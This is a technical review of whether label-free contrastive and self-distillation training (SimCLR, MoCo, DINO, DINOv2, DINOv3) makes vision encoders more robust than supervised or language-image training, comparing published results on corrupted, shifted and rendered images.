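Contrastive training without labels does not consistently make a model more robust. When training images and augmentations are the same, contrastive and supervised networks usually lose similar amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar images. But some studies report a clear advantage for contrastive training, and others a clear disadvantage. These studies differ in whether the network also used labels, which images the researchers corrupted, and how they trained the classifier on top of the encoder.

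### Why one might expect a gain

Contrastive training teaches a network to give two crops of a photograph similar representations even when their colours and sharpness differ. Such a network might also cope with noise or fog. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. They were also interested in human vision, since people learn to recognise new objects without hundreds of labelled examples of each.

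Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, give a different reason. If a cow's shape and the pasture behind it both predict the label "cow", a supervised network needs only one of them. A contrastive network is trained to distinguish each photograph from thousands of others, so it is more likely to keep both. If the pasture later stops predicting the label, the representation still contains the shape.

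The same reasoning can also predict that contrastive training makes a model less robust. The background helps identify which photograph a crop came from, so a contrastive network may represent it in more detail than a supervised network does. A classifier on top of that network could then come to depend on the background.

### Eight contrastive networks against 24 supervised ones

Geirhos and colleagues compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones on twelve kinds of image degradation, and in 2021 they extended the comparison to the 17 datasets of model-vs-human. All eight contrastive networks belong to the ResNet-50 family, and each has a linear classifier on top of its encoder. Three are SimCLR networks of different widths, where ×4 means four times the normal width. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 17 datasets.

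| Network | Training | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 (lowest of the 24) | supervised | 40.1 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 55.9 |
| DenseNet-201 (highest of the 24) | supervised | 62.1 |
| InsDis | contrastive | 46.8 |
| PIRL | contrastive | 48.9 |
| MoCo | contrastive | 50.2 |
| MoCoV2 | contrastive | 57.1 |
| InfoMin | contrastive | 57.1 |
| SimCLR ×1 | contrastive | 59.6 |
| SimCLR ×2 | contrastive | 64.4 |
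| SimCLR ×4 | contrastive | 67.7 |

The five contrastive networks other than SimCLR score between 46.8% and 57.1%, well inside the supervised range. The best, MoCoV2, beats the supervised ResNet-50 by 1.2 points, while the worst, InsDis, trails it by 9.1. Although the five share an architecture, their scores span 10.3 points, more than MoCoV2's lead over supervised training.

SimCLR does better, though part of its lead comes from its larger networks. At normal width, it beats the supervised ResNet-50 by 3.7 points but scores below DenseNet-201. Only the wider versions beat all 24 supervised networks.

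SimCLR's improvement is also concentrated in a few kinds of image damage: uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. This looked remarkable in 2020, because SimCLR's augmentations include neither noise nor high-pass filtering. Its training may have included changes in contrast, though, since colour distortion normally does. Geirhos and colleagues could not yet tell whether the improvement came from the contrastive objective or the augmentations.

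### Giving supervised networks the same augmentations

The control in the 2021 study separates the two explanations:

1. Take SimCLR networks of two widths, ×1 and ×4.
2. Pair each with a supervised network of the same width that trained with SimCLR's augmentations. Katherine Hermann and her collaborators had already trained such networks for a study of texture bias.
3. Test both members of each pair on the same degraded images.
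4. Compare their accuracies. If the contrastive objective produced SimCLR's robustness, the supervised network should do worse. If the augmentations produced it, the two should do about equally well.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the supervised networks generalised in the same way. Training on crops with blur and distorted colours had made the networks more resistant to noise, whether or not the loss used labels.

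Two pairs are a small sample, and both come from one contrastive method. Geirhos and colleagues' regression on the OOD accuracies of the 52 models in the study supports the same conclusion, although it does not match models by augmentation. They added a predictor only when it significantly improved the fit. The final regression included dataset size and architecture, but not whether training was supervised or self-supervised.

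These tests mostly use artificially degraded images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied natural shifts in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To find out whether CLIP's robustness comes from its contrastive loss, they tested three image-only methods trained on ImageNet (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV), which differ considerably in their augmentations and in how they avoid giving every image the same representation. All three showed little or no effective robustness, meaning that their accuracy on new photographs, sketches and renditions was about the same as that expected of a supervised network with equal ImageNet accuracy.

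Fang and colleagues did not match augmentations, but that matters less here than it did for SimCLR's noise results, because there is no gain that the augmentations might explain. Something else could still have cancelled out a small benefit of the objective, but that would have to happen in three rather different methods.

### Replacing the labels or adding to them

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2019 that self-supervision can improve robustness. Geirhos and colleagues note that their own results contrast with this, and that the earlier gains came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The 2019 work also differed in using self-supervision as an extra task alongside the labels, so its gains do not imply that a network trained without labels will be more robust.

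*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested both arrangements by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet with five losses. The first was cross-entropy, and the second was MoCoV2's label-free contrastive loss. The third, a supervised contrastive loss, uses the labels to choose the positives, so a photograph of a poodle should match other photographs of poodles as well as its own altered copy. The fourth added the label-free loss to cross-entropy, and the fifth added it to the supervised contrastive loss. The table shows accuracy (%), except in the last column, which gives the average error rate on corrupted images.

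| Loss | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6 | 35.8 | 3.4 | 60.8 |
| Label-free contrastive | 66.1 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 68.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 54.2 |
| Cross-entropy + label-free | 77.5 | 41.0 | 7.7 | 54.3 |
| Supervised contrastive + label-free | 77.1 | 38.6 | 6.4 | 54.4 |

The label-free network did worst on every test. Islam and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses generally improve robustness, but the table supports this only for losses that also use labels. Adding the label-free loss to one that uses labels does not always help either. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.2 points when added to cross-entropy, but lowered it by 3.4 points when added to the supervised contrastive loss.

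Augmentation may explain some of the gain over cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network was trained with the usual mild augmentations, whereas both parts of the combined loss used MoCo's stronger ones. Islam and colleagues also trained a cross-entropy network with colour changes, random greyscale and blur, but compared it with the others only on transfer to new tasks, where the stronger augmentations helped little. A robustness test of that network is the most important missing experiment after the SimCLR control.

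The label-free network was 10.5 points less accurate than the cross-entropy network on clean ImageNet, so its last place on ImageNet-C doesn't show that corruption affects it more. Its accuracy fell by 34.9 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 37.4 for the cross-entropy network. But it lost a larger proportion of its clean accuracy, keeping 47% compared with 51%. Either network can therefore be reported as more robust, depending on whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion of clean accuracy.

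Islam and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated network, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the label-free network had an error of 1.6%, against 6.6% for the cross-entropy network. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the label-free network was worse, with 25.1% against 19.5%. On ImageNet-A it was again better calibrated, with 48.5% against 55.0%, but both networks were badly overconfident and almost all of their answers were wrong.

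### A matched pair that favours labels

Karthik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning*, compared supervised and contrastive training using the same augmentations for both (SimCLR's, without the blur). They trained two ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet for 200 epochs (passes over the data), one with cross-entropy and one with InfoNCE. Then they froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier on each.

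The ImageNet-C comparison used the version of the corruption score that first subtracts each network's errors on clean images. The supervised network scored 91.1% and the contrastive one 95.4%, where lower is better. The contrastive network was also less accurate on clean ImageNet. Lower accuracy normally helps on a score like this, because the network has fewer correct answers to lose, so the contrastive network's larger drop is fairly good evidence that it is less robust to corruption in this setting.

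The experiment was small in scale. It used ResNet-18, a small network, and batches of 128 images, although this version of InfoNCE takes its negatives from a stored memory bank instead of the batch. The result of a comparison can also depend on training length. On seven other image-recognition tasks, the supervised encoder was ahead for the first 10 to 15 epochs, then the contrastive encoder overtook it and stayed ahead. Those tasks measure how useful the representation is for new classes, and the contrastive encoder's advantage on them did not come with better resistance to corruption.

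### Corrupted test images and corrupted training images

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) gives two answers to its own question. In its first set of tests, encoders train on clean ImageNet and then classify images from five other datasets, such as cars and aircraft. The corruptions are unusual. Gamma distortion makes images much darker or brighter, and patch shuffling either rearranges square pieces of the image or scrambles the pixels within each piece. Robustness is the share of clean accuracy that disappears:

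$$\Delta = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two supervised ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average. Nine trained without labels, including some trained by methods that don't use negatives, all lost less, between 32.8% and 36.5%. The experiment assigns each image the class of its nearest neighbours among the representations, so the difference does not come from a linear classifier.

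But these were downloaded networks, each with its own training recipe. The results for vision transformers show how much a recipe can matter. At one setting of gamma distortion, which darkens or brightens images, the supervised transformer ViT lost 24.2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DeiT, also supervised, lost 4.9%. Among the transformers trained without labels, DINO lost 4.0%, MoCo-v3 lost 4.4%, and MAE, which learns by reconstructing images, lost 7.9%. DeiT was trained with labels and lost about as little accuracy as the best of these, so most of ViT's extra loss on this corruption must come from something other than labels.

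Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that the loss itself affects robustness, and that a supervised network can benefit from a change to the loss while still using labels. Supervised training packs the representations of each class closely together, whereas contrastive training spreads representations out, within classes as well as between them. To test whether this spread matters, the experiment added a small term rewarding it to the supervised loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, at 94.2%, while accuracy on images cut into pieces and rearranged rose from 39.7% to 44.3%. Changing the sign of the term, so that it rewarded tighter packing, lowered accuracy on the rearranged images to 37.9%.

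The second set of tests corrupts the images used to train the encoder, and here the contrastive networks usually lose more accuracy than the supervised ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCoV2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy across eight settings of gamma distortion and shuffling. The supervised network lost 11.0%, calculated from its results in the individual settings (the paper reports an average of 6.65%, which does not match those results).

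Much of this loss came from the order of two processing steps. At first, the program shuffled each image and then took random crops. These crops cut across the shuffled pieces, so two crops of one image no longer shared a consistent layout. A supervised network can still learn from the label, but a contrastive network learns only by matching the crops. When the program cropped first and shuffled afterwards, every training image had its pieces rearranged in the same way. With the finer rearrangement of CIFAR-10 images, this raised MoCo's accuracy from 59.5% to 73.5%, compared with 82.6% on clean data. Its relative loss was then 11.0%, slightly below the 12.6% of a supervised network under the same procedure.

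Contrastive training is less sensitive than supervised training to changes in the dataset as a whole. When computer-generated copies replaced the CIFAR-10 training images, the supervised network lost 7.7% of its accuracy on average and MoCoV2, the contrastive network, lost 0.9%. Another test compared a training set with equal numbers of images per class to one in which some classes had very few. On the rare classes, the imbalance reduced the supervised network's accuracy from 44.9% to 41.0%, while MoCoV2's stayed near 31%, about ten points lower.

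Cole, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, also damaged only the images used to train the encoder, then trained and tested the linear classifier on clean ImageNet images. Halving the resolution and enlarging the images again lowered SimCLR's accuracy by around 15%, and reducing the resolution to a quarter lowered it by around 34%. The same changes lowered the supervised network's accuracy much less. Heavy JPEG compression and random black and white pixels harmed SimCLR relatively little, although JPEG compression was among the more harmful corruptions for the supervised network.

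Such experiments test whether an encoder can learn from poor images, which matters for a hospital or a wildlife project that has only blurred ones. ImageNet-C tests how well a trained network handles images worse than those it was trained on. A contrastive network can do badly on the first test and well on the second, so these papers can reach different conclusions about robustness without contradicting each other.

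### Is the encoder or the classifier at fault?

The results on misleading backgrounds conflict more directly. Karthik and colleagues tested their matched supervised and contrastive encoders on Waterbirds, and the supervised encoder was more accurate on birds whose background did not match, such as landbirds over water. They suggest that training with labels made the supervised encoder focus on objects, while the contrastive encoder also represented the surroundings.

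Another of their tests supports part of this explanation. They used photographs of toys taken with controlled lighting and camera angles, and trained classifiers to recognise the toy, the lighting or the camera position. The contrastive encoder led by 23.9 points on lighting and 16.2 on camera elevation. But it was also better at recognising the toys, so it had not lost information about objects by keeping more about lighting and camera position.

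In the Waterbirds training set, nearly all the birds appear on matching backgrounds. If the encoder represents the background well, a classifier trained on these images can use it to predict most of their labels. The result may therefore reflect the classifier's training data as much as the encoder.

Shi and colleagues designed a way to tell whether a failure comes from the encoder or from the classifier on top of it. They trained the encoder on data with a misleading cue, froze it, and then trained two linear classifiers, one on the same misleading data and the other on a small set of shifted images, in which the cue is absent or different. If only the second classifier succeeds, the encoder kept the useful information and the first classifier failed to use it. They used the same augmentations to train all the encoders in the study.

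One of the datasets joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and the task is to classify the photograph. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one with an aeroplane, so the digit alone predicts the class. In the shifted images, the pairing is random. A second dataset ties the colour of a shape to its form. The other two contain real images. Camelyon17 has tissue scans from different hospitals, and FMoW has satellite images from different parts of the world. The table shows accuracy (%) on shifted images. For FMoW, this is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

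| Task | Supervised, original classifier | Supervised, retrained classifier | SimCLR, original classifier | SimCLR, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph | 50.7 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 85.8 |
| Colour and shape | 33.3 | 44.0 | 33.3 | 87.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| FMoW | 28.7 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 29.9 |

With the original classifier, both networks fail completely on the two artificial tasks, where chance accuracy is 50% and 33%. Retraining the classifier lets the SimCLR network succeed, but the supervised network still mostly fails. The supervised encoder had discarded nearly all information about the photograph, while the SimCLR encoder had kept it but the original classifier had not used it.

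This makes the Waterbirds result compatible with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that label-free representations are more robust. An encoder that represents both the bird and the background can do badly with a classifier that learned to use the background, then do well once the classifier is retrained on images where the background doesn't predict the bird. But retraining requires labelled images from the new setting. Without them, the relevant accuracies are those in the "original classifier" columns, where SimCLR has no advantage on the artificial tasks.

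The advantage is also smaller on real images. SimCLR leads supervised training by 5.9 points on Camelyon17 after retraining and trails it by 5.7 on FMoW. Shi and colleagues then made the real tasks harder by choosing training images so that the domain, such as the hospital, fully predicted the label. On Camelyon17, SimCLR and two related label-free methods averaged 80.9%, compared with 73.4% for supervised training. Even with so strong a cue, the label-free average on FMoW was only slightly higher, at 26.9% compared with 25.7%.

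Shi and colleagues put much weight on the size of the drop from familiar to shifted data. For FMoW this is 37.7 points for the supervised network and 10.7 for SimCLR, even with the retrained classifier on the shifted side. Yet the supervised network is still the more accurate one after the shift, because it started so much higher. SimCLR's accuracy on familiar data is a better forecast of what it will do elsewhere, which is useful to know before deploying it, but it would get more of the satellite images wrong. (Shi and colleagues call a plain accuracy drop "effective robustness", so their figures are not comparable with those of Fang and colleagues.)

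### How a contrastive loss can settle on a shortcut

Contrastive training often keeps several features of the input, but the loss does not require it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains theoretically why minimising InfoNCE can produce an encoder that suppresses, or discards, some features of its input.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every training photograph has a distinctive bird and a distinctive background, and the augmentations change neither. An encoder that represents only the background can give two copies of one photograph a similarity of 1 and copies of different photographs a similarity of 0. With three negatives and a temperature of 0.1, its loss is

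$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \frac{3}{e^{10}}\right) \approx 0.0001$$

An encoder that represents only the bird can reach exactly the same loss as one that represents only the background, because the loss depends on the similarities between representations, regardless of which part of the image produced them. Once the encoder has reached this low a loss using the background alone, representing the bird as well would barely reduce it further. Adding more negatives changes this only if some of them have backgrounds that are hard to tell apart from the original image's background.

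The augmentations determine which shortcuts a model can use in contrastive training. For example, crops of the same photograph have similar colour histograms, so a model can match them by colour alone. SimCLR's colour distortion removes this shortcut. This helps explain why augmentation has such a large effect in contrastive training.

The training images matter as well. Cole and colleagues trained SimCLR on a million images from one source and on a million images pooled from four: ImageNet, wildlife photographs, pictures of places and aerial images. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 64.4% with the encoder trained on ImageNet alone and 57.4% with the pooled one. The pooled encoder also did worse on wildlife and places than encoders trained on those images alone. Part of the reason may be that the pooled set had fewer images of each kind, but the pooled encoder also did worse than encoders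 trained on only a quarter of a million images from the right source. Cole and colleagues suspect that varied images are too easy to tell apart. An aerial image and a photograph of a frog differ in so many ways that the network can separate them without learning much about either.

The same mechanism could explain which classes contrastive networks confuse. On wildlife photographs, SimCLR and a supervised network were about equally good at identifying the kingdom (such as plant or animal). At the level of species, SimCLR reached 49.3% and the supervised network 79.1%, although the supervised network had also trained on more images. The gap was smaller on ImageNet (64.4% against 74.1%) and smallest for types of place (50.1% against 53.9%), where the classes are broadest. Cole and colleagues propose that subtle markings rarely help to tell one random photograph from another, so contrastive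 training does little to make a network learn them. Colour distortion might also have destroyed markings that distinguish species. They doubt that colour distortion is the whole explanation, because a milder decline from broad to fine classes also appears on ImageNet, for which SimCLR's augmentations were designed.

One remedy is to change the matching task so that the encoder can't solve it with a single feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proposes implicit feature modification, which pushes the encoder to use several features to tell images apart, and reports that this reduces suppression and improves generalisation. Shi and colleagues point out that this work reached less favourable conclusions about contrastive training than theirs did, and that it did not separate the encoder's failures from the classifier's. Their own results still varied considerably by method.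 In the task with coloured shapes, the retrained classifier recovered the shape 87.8% of the time from SimCLR's representation, but only 69.2% from that of SimSiam, which also learns by matching altered copies of an image.

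## Does label-free training become more robust at larger scale?

Label-free encoders have become much more robust as they have grown. Early ones did poorly on drawings and difficult photographs. The largest one from 2025 comes within about two points of the best language-image models on these tests and beats them on corrupted images. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the training objective, because later models also had more parameters and were trained on more images, which were selected more carefully.

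### Self-distillation and masked images

The large label-free models don't use SimCLR's contrastive loss. They build on DINO, a 2021 method that trains two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher:

1. Take several random crops of an image and give the two networks different ones.
2. Each network scores its crop against thousands of categories that have no names or fixed meaning. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
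3. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
4. Set the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's recent weights.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ and the student's $p_s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

This is the supervised loss with the teacher's output in place of a human label. If the teacher assigns three categories probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.89. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.80.

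DINO has no negatives, so it needs another way to stop the networks from giving every image the same output. It subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which keeps one category from scoring highest for every image. A low temperature in the teacher's softmax prevents the opposite failure, in which all categories get equal probability.

MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides many of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. This loss does not require two photographs of dogs to have similar representations. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) classified each ImageNet photograph by the classes of its nearest neighbours among the representations. Accuracy was 49.4% with a large MAE encoder and 78.6% with a much smaller DINO encoder. With a linear probe the gap almost closed (76.6% against 79.2%), so MAE's representation contained much of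 the information needed to classify the images but did not group them by class.

DINOv2 combines the two ideas. It adds a masked-patch loss called iBOT, in which the student sees an image with patches missing and predicts the teacher's output for those patches, instead of their pixels. A third term, KoLeo, pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which is part of what negatives do in SimCLR. DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe, starts from the same mixture:

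$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion in the largest DINOv2 model. A later training phase keeps the similarities between patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the network. This mainly helps with tasks such as outlining objects.

### DINOv2 against OpenCLIP

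Oquab and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on shifted images. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. The table shows accuracy (%), except in the last column, where lower is better.

| Encoder | Training images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-H | 1.3 million | 10.2 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 61.4 |
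| DINO, ViT-B | 1.3 million | 23.9 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 56.6 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | 14 million | 41.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 43.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 142 million | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 142 million | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G | 2 billion | 63.8 | 87.8 | 66.4 | 45.3 |

The largest DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (86.5% and 86.2%), so ordinary accuracy alone doesn't explain their differences under distribution shift. DINOv2 leads by 12.1 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A and has a much lower error on corrupted images, while OpenCLIP leads by 9.0 points on renditions and 3.9 on sketches.

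Within the DINOv2 family, the biggest model, ViT-g, does far better than the smallest on every test. The difference is not purely an effect of size, because Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller models to imitate the ViT-g. A ViT-L trained from scratch averaged 69.5% over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 74.5% for one that imitated the ViT-g.

### DINOv3 against newer language-image models

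Siméoni and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with larger input images, which is why DINOv2 scores higher here. SigLIP 2 and PE (Meta's Perception Encoder) are both trained on images with text.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO, 7B | 85.9 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 31.2 |
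| DINOv3, 7B | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g | 89.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 30.0 |
| PE, ViT-G | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 22.7 |

DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 make the fairest comparison by size, with about a billion parameters each. SigLIP 2 does better on every test except corruption, and its lead is 12.2 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual angles. DINOv3 has the lowest corruption error and nearly matches the language-image models on the other tests, but it has several times as many parameters as DINOv2 or SigLIP 2.

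DINOv2's lead on ImageNet-A in 2023 was therefore not a lasting advantage of label-free training, and models trained without captions need not trail on renditions by as much as OpenCLIP's wide lead suggested. Models of the same kind also differ a great deal. Franca, another label-free ViT-g, scores 67.6% on ImageNet-R, 13.5 points below DINOv2. Its corruption error of 40.0 is higher than that of any language-image model in the comparison.

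Corruption is the only shift on which the largest label-free model leads in both studies. Augmentation could explain part of this lead, as it did for SimCLR. DINO's training includes blurring and colour distortion, while CLIP's normally uses little more than cropping. But this explanation is a guess, because neither study trained a language-image model with DINO's augmentations.

### What curation contributes

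Oquab and colleagues built DINOv2's dataset by starting with ImageNet and other established datasets, then searching 1.2 billion web images for similar pictures. About 79% of the dataset's 142 million images come from ImageNet-22k, the larger collection behind ImageNet, or from searches based on ImageNet photographs, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The search supplied 32 images for every photograph in the standard ImageNet training set. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of test images, but the dataset is still weighted heavily towards the kinds of images in the tests.

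They also trained the same network on four datasets, with the same number of weight updates each time. ADE20K tests whether a linear layer can label every region of a scene, and it is scored differently from the rest. Places205 tests recognition of scene types.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ADE20K | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 | 46.6 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 test classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 46.2 | 66.5 |
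| 142 million uncurated web images | 83.3 | 59.4 | 48.5 | 67.2 |
| 142 million curated images | 85.8 | 73.9 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

Replacing uncurated training images with curated ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 14.5 points. In similar experiments, adding the KoLeo term to the loss raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding the masked-patch term raised it by 0.8. ImageNet-A scores climb steeply with ordinary accuracy, so some of the 14.5 points reflects a better ImageNet classifier rather than a specific gain on hard images. Even so, the choice of images mattered much more than either term. Adding one term is a smaller change than replacing the whole objective, so these results don't show that the objective is unimportant.

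Web-DINO's results support the same interpretation. Fan and colleagues trained it with the DINOv2 method on two billion web images that were not selected for similarity to ImageNet. It has about six times as many parameters as the DINOv2 ViT-g but does worse than that model on every test in the table above except ObjectNet.

The training images alone don't determine robustness either. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained encoders called Proteus to imitate DINOv2 on only the 1.2 million standard ImageNet photographs. A Proteus ViT-B reached 63.4% on ImageNet-R and 51.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, close to a DINOv2 encoder of the same size (63.9% and 50.5%). The original DINO ViT-B, trained on the same photographs without a pretrained model to imitate, reached 37.0% and 25.5% in Oquab and colleagues' tests. Proteus and DINO also differ in patch size, but the gap between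 them is large. A network can apparently learn to handle drawings from a dataset with very few of them, if its training targets come from a model that has seen many more images. Proteus also had a lower corruption error than DINOv2 (38.6 against 42.8), but did slightly worse on ImageNet-A.

### Comparisons on the same images

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained encoders on many tasks, including classification under distribution shift. Convolutional networks trained with labels on large datasets did best on most tasks. Label-free encoders were highly competitive with supervised encoders that had the same architecture and a similar amount of training data, which suggested that part of the supervised lead came from more training data.

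The CLIP and DINO encoders that Liu and colleagues trained on the same 10 million images were about equally accurate on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, DINO led by 86.0% to 82.8%. Its lead on the original CIFAR-10 was 1.4 points, so it also lost less accuracy on the new images. Both new test sets differ only mildly from the originals, and Liu and colleagues did not test the encoders on drawings or corrupted images.

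Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that only one of the two encoders represented as very similar. CLIP tended to group images by object or by the text in them, even across different styles, whereas DINO responded more to colour and style. That could explain why language-image models do best on renditions. If style strongly affects a representation, a painted dog may be far from the photographed dogs the linear classifier was trained on. DINOv3's 91.1% on ImageNet-R suggests that enough data and parameters can largely overcome this problem.

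Fan and colleagues ran the largest matched comparison. They trained DINOv2-style and CLIP models with one to seven billion parameters on the same two billion images, giving captions only to CLIP. They then connected each frozen encoder to a language model and tested the pair on questions about images.

| Parameters | Web-DINO, average score | CLIP, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
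| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

Web-DINO continued to improve with size, while CLIP levelled off at around three billion parameters, so captions would have looked better only in a comparison of smaller models. Fan and colleagues did not test either family on shifted versions of ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues tested Web-DINO on them, but not its CLIP counterpart. Testing both would best separate the effect of captions from that of the training data at this scale, and would require only linear probes on existing encoders.

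A result from Fan and colleagues shows how easily an effect of data can be mistaken for an effect of language. On questions about text and charts, CLIP scored 36.1 and Web-DINO scored 26.8, both with two billion parameters. When they retrained Web-DINO on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, its score rose to 40.4.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) compares label-free and supervised training by testing classifiers on shifts such as snow and cartoon style, applied at increasing strength. Among ViT-B networks trained on the same images, those pretrained with MAE, DINO or MoCo-v3 and then fine-tuned were more robust than a purely supervised one. Label-free pretraining also helped more than adding supervised training on a larger dataset. Fine-tuning uses labels, so this agrees with the earlier finding that a label-free loss can help when used alongside labels rather than in place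 of them. It also shows that MAE's poor results with frozen encoders don't apply to fine-tuned networks.

### How far do representations move?

Accuracy on corrupted images depends on both the encoder and the classifier. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the encoder's robustness directly. They tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders on photographs of everyday objects, food and indoor scenes, altered in nine ways, including JPEG compression, blur and noise.

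For each photograph and each kind of change, they made versions at five evenly spaced strengths. They scaled all the representations to length one and found the smallest ball that contains them. Its radius, which they call DivergenceRadius, is 0 if all the representations are identical and at most 1. For two representations with a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1.

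Neither objective was consistently more stable. Of two ViT-L encoders, DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression, fog, Gaussian noise, glass blur and changes in brightness or contrast, while CLIP was more stable under defocus blur, frost and elastic distortion. On ImageNet photographs, the average radius (smaller means more stable) under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. The defocus result counts somewhat against the idea that DINO's augmentations explain its robustness, since they include blurring.

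Radii are not fully comparable between models. The KoLeo loss term trains DINOv2 to spread images apart, so a movement of 0.1 is less likely to carry an image into another class. The radius is more informative within a single model, where accuracy on altered images fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew.

Larger CLIP encoders generally moved more than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder moved less. Liu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this contrast to the different training settings. But the DINOv2 result comes from a single pair of encoders, and the smaller one was trained to imitate the larger. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points for CLIP and 1.9 for DINOv2 over the nine changes. These results don't settle the matter, because the study compared a zero-shot CLIP ViT-L with a larger DINOv2 encoder that had a linear classifier trained on labels.

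One can also train a model directly for stability. Liu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet photographs so that compressed and uncompressed versions had similar representations. The radius shrank, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

### Human choices in label-free data

Lao argues that unlabelled images still carry human supervision, because people decide what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to collect. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are good examples. Oquab and colleagues searched for DINOv2's training images with a network trained on ImageNet-22k, and Siméoni and colleagues then used DINOv2 to sort the images for DINOv3. One in ten of DINOv3's training batches contained only standard ImageNet photographs. So although DINOv3 learned without labels, its training images still reflect the categories that ImageNet's makers chose.

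Lao also claims that DINO models get worse when the training data grows to include more generic images that don't centre on one object. Lao's explanation is that the loss trains the network to treat two crops of an image as the same thing, even if one crop of a street scene shows a bicycle and the other a shop window. Lao supports the claim that performance declines with a graph of ImageNet accuracy that draws on the DINO and DINOv2 papers.

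Oquab and colleagues' results on four datasets confirm the drop but cast doubt on the explanation. Training on 142 million uncurated images gave lower ImageNet accuracy than training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-22k (83.3% against 85.9%), but a better score on ADE20K and a marginally better one on Places205, both scene datasets. If crowded images broke the objective, the features should have been worse for scenes too. A simpler explanation is that an encoder does best on images like those it trained on.

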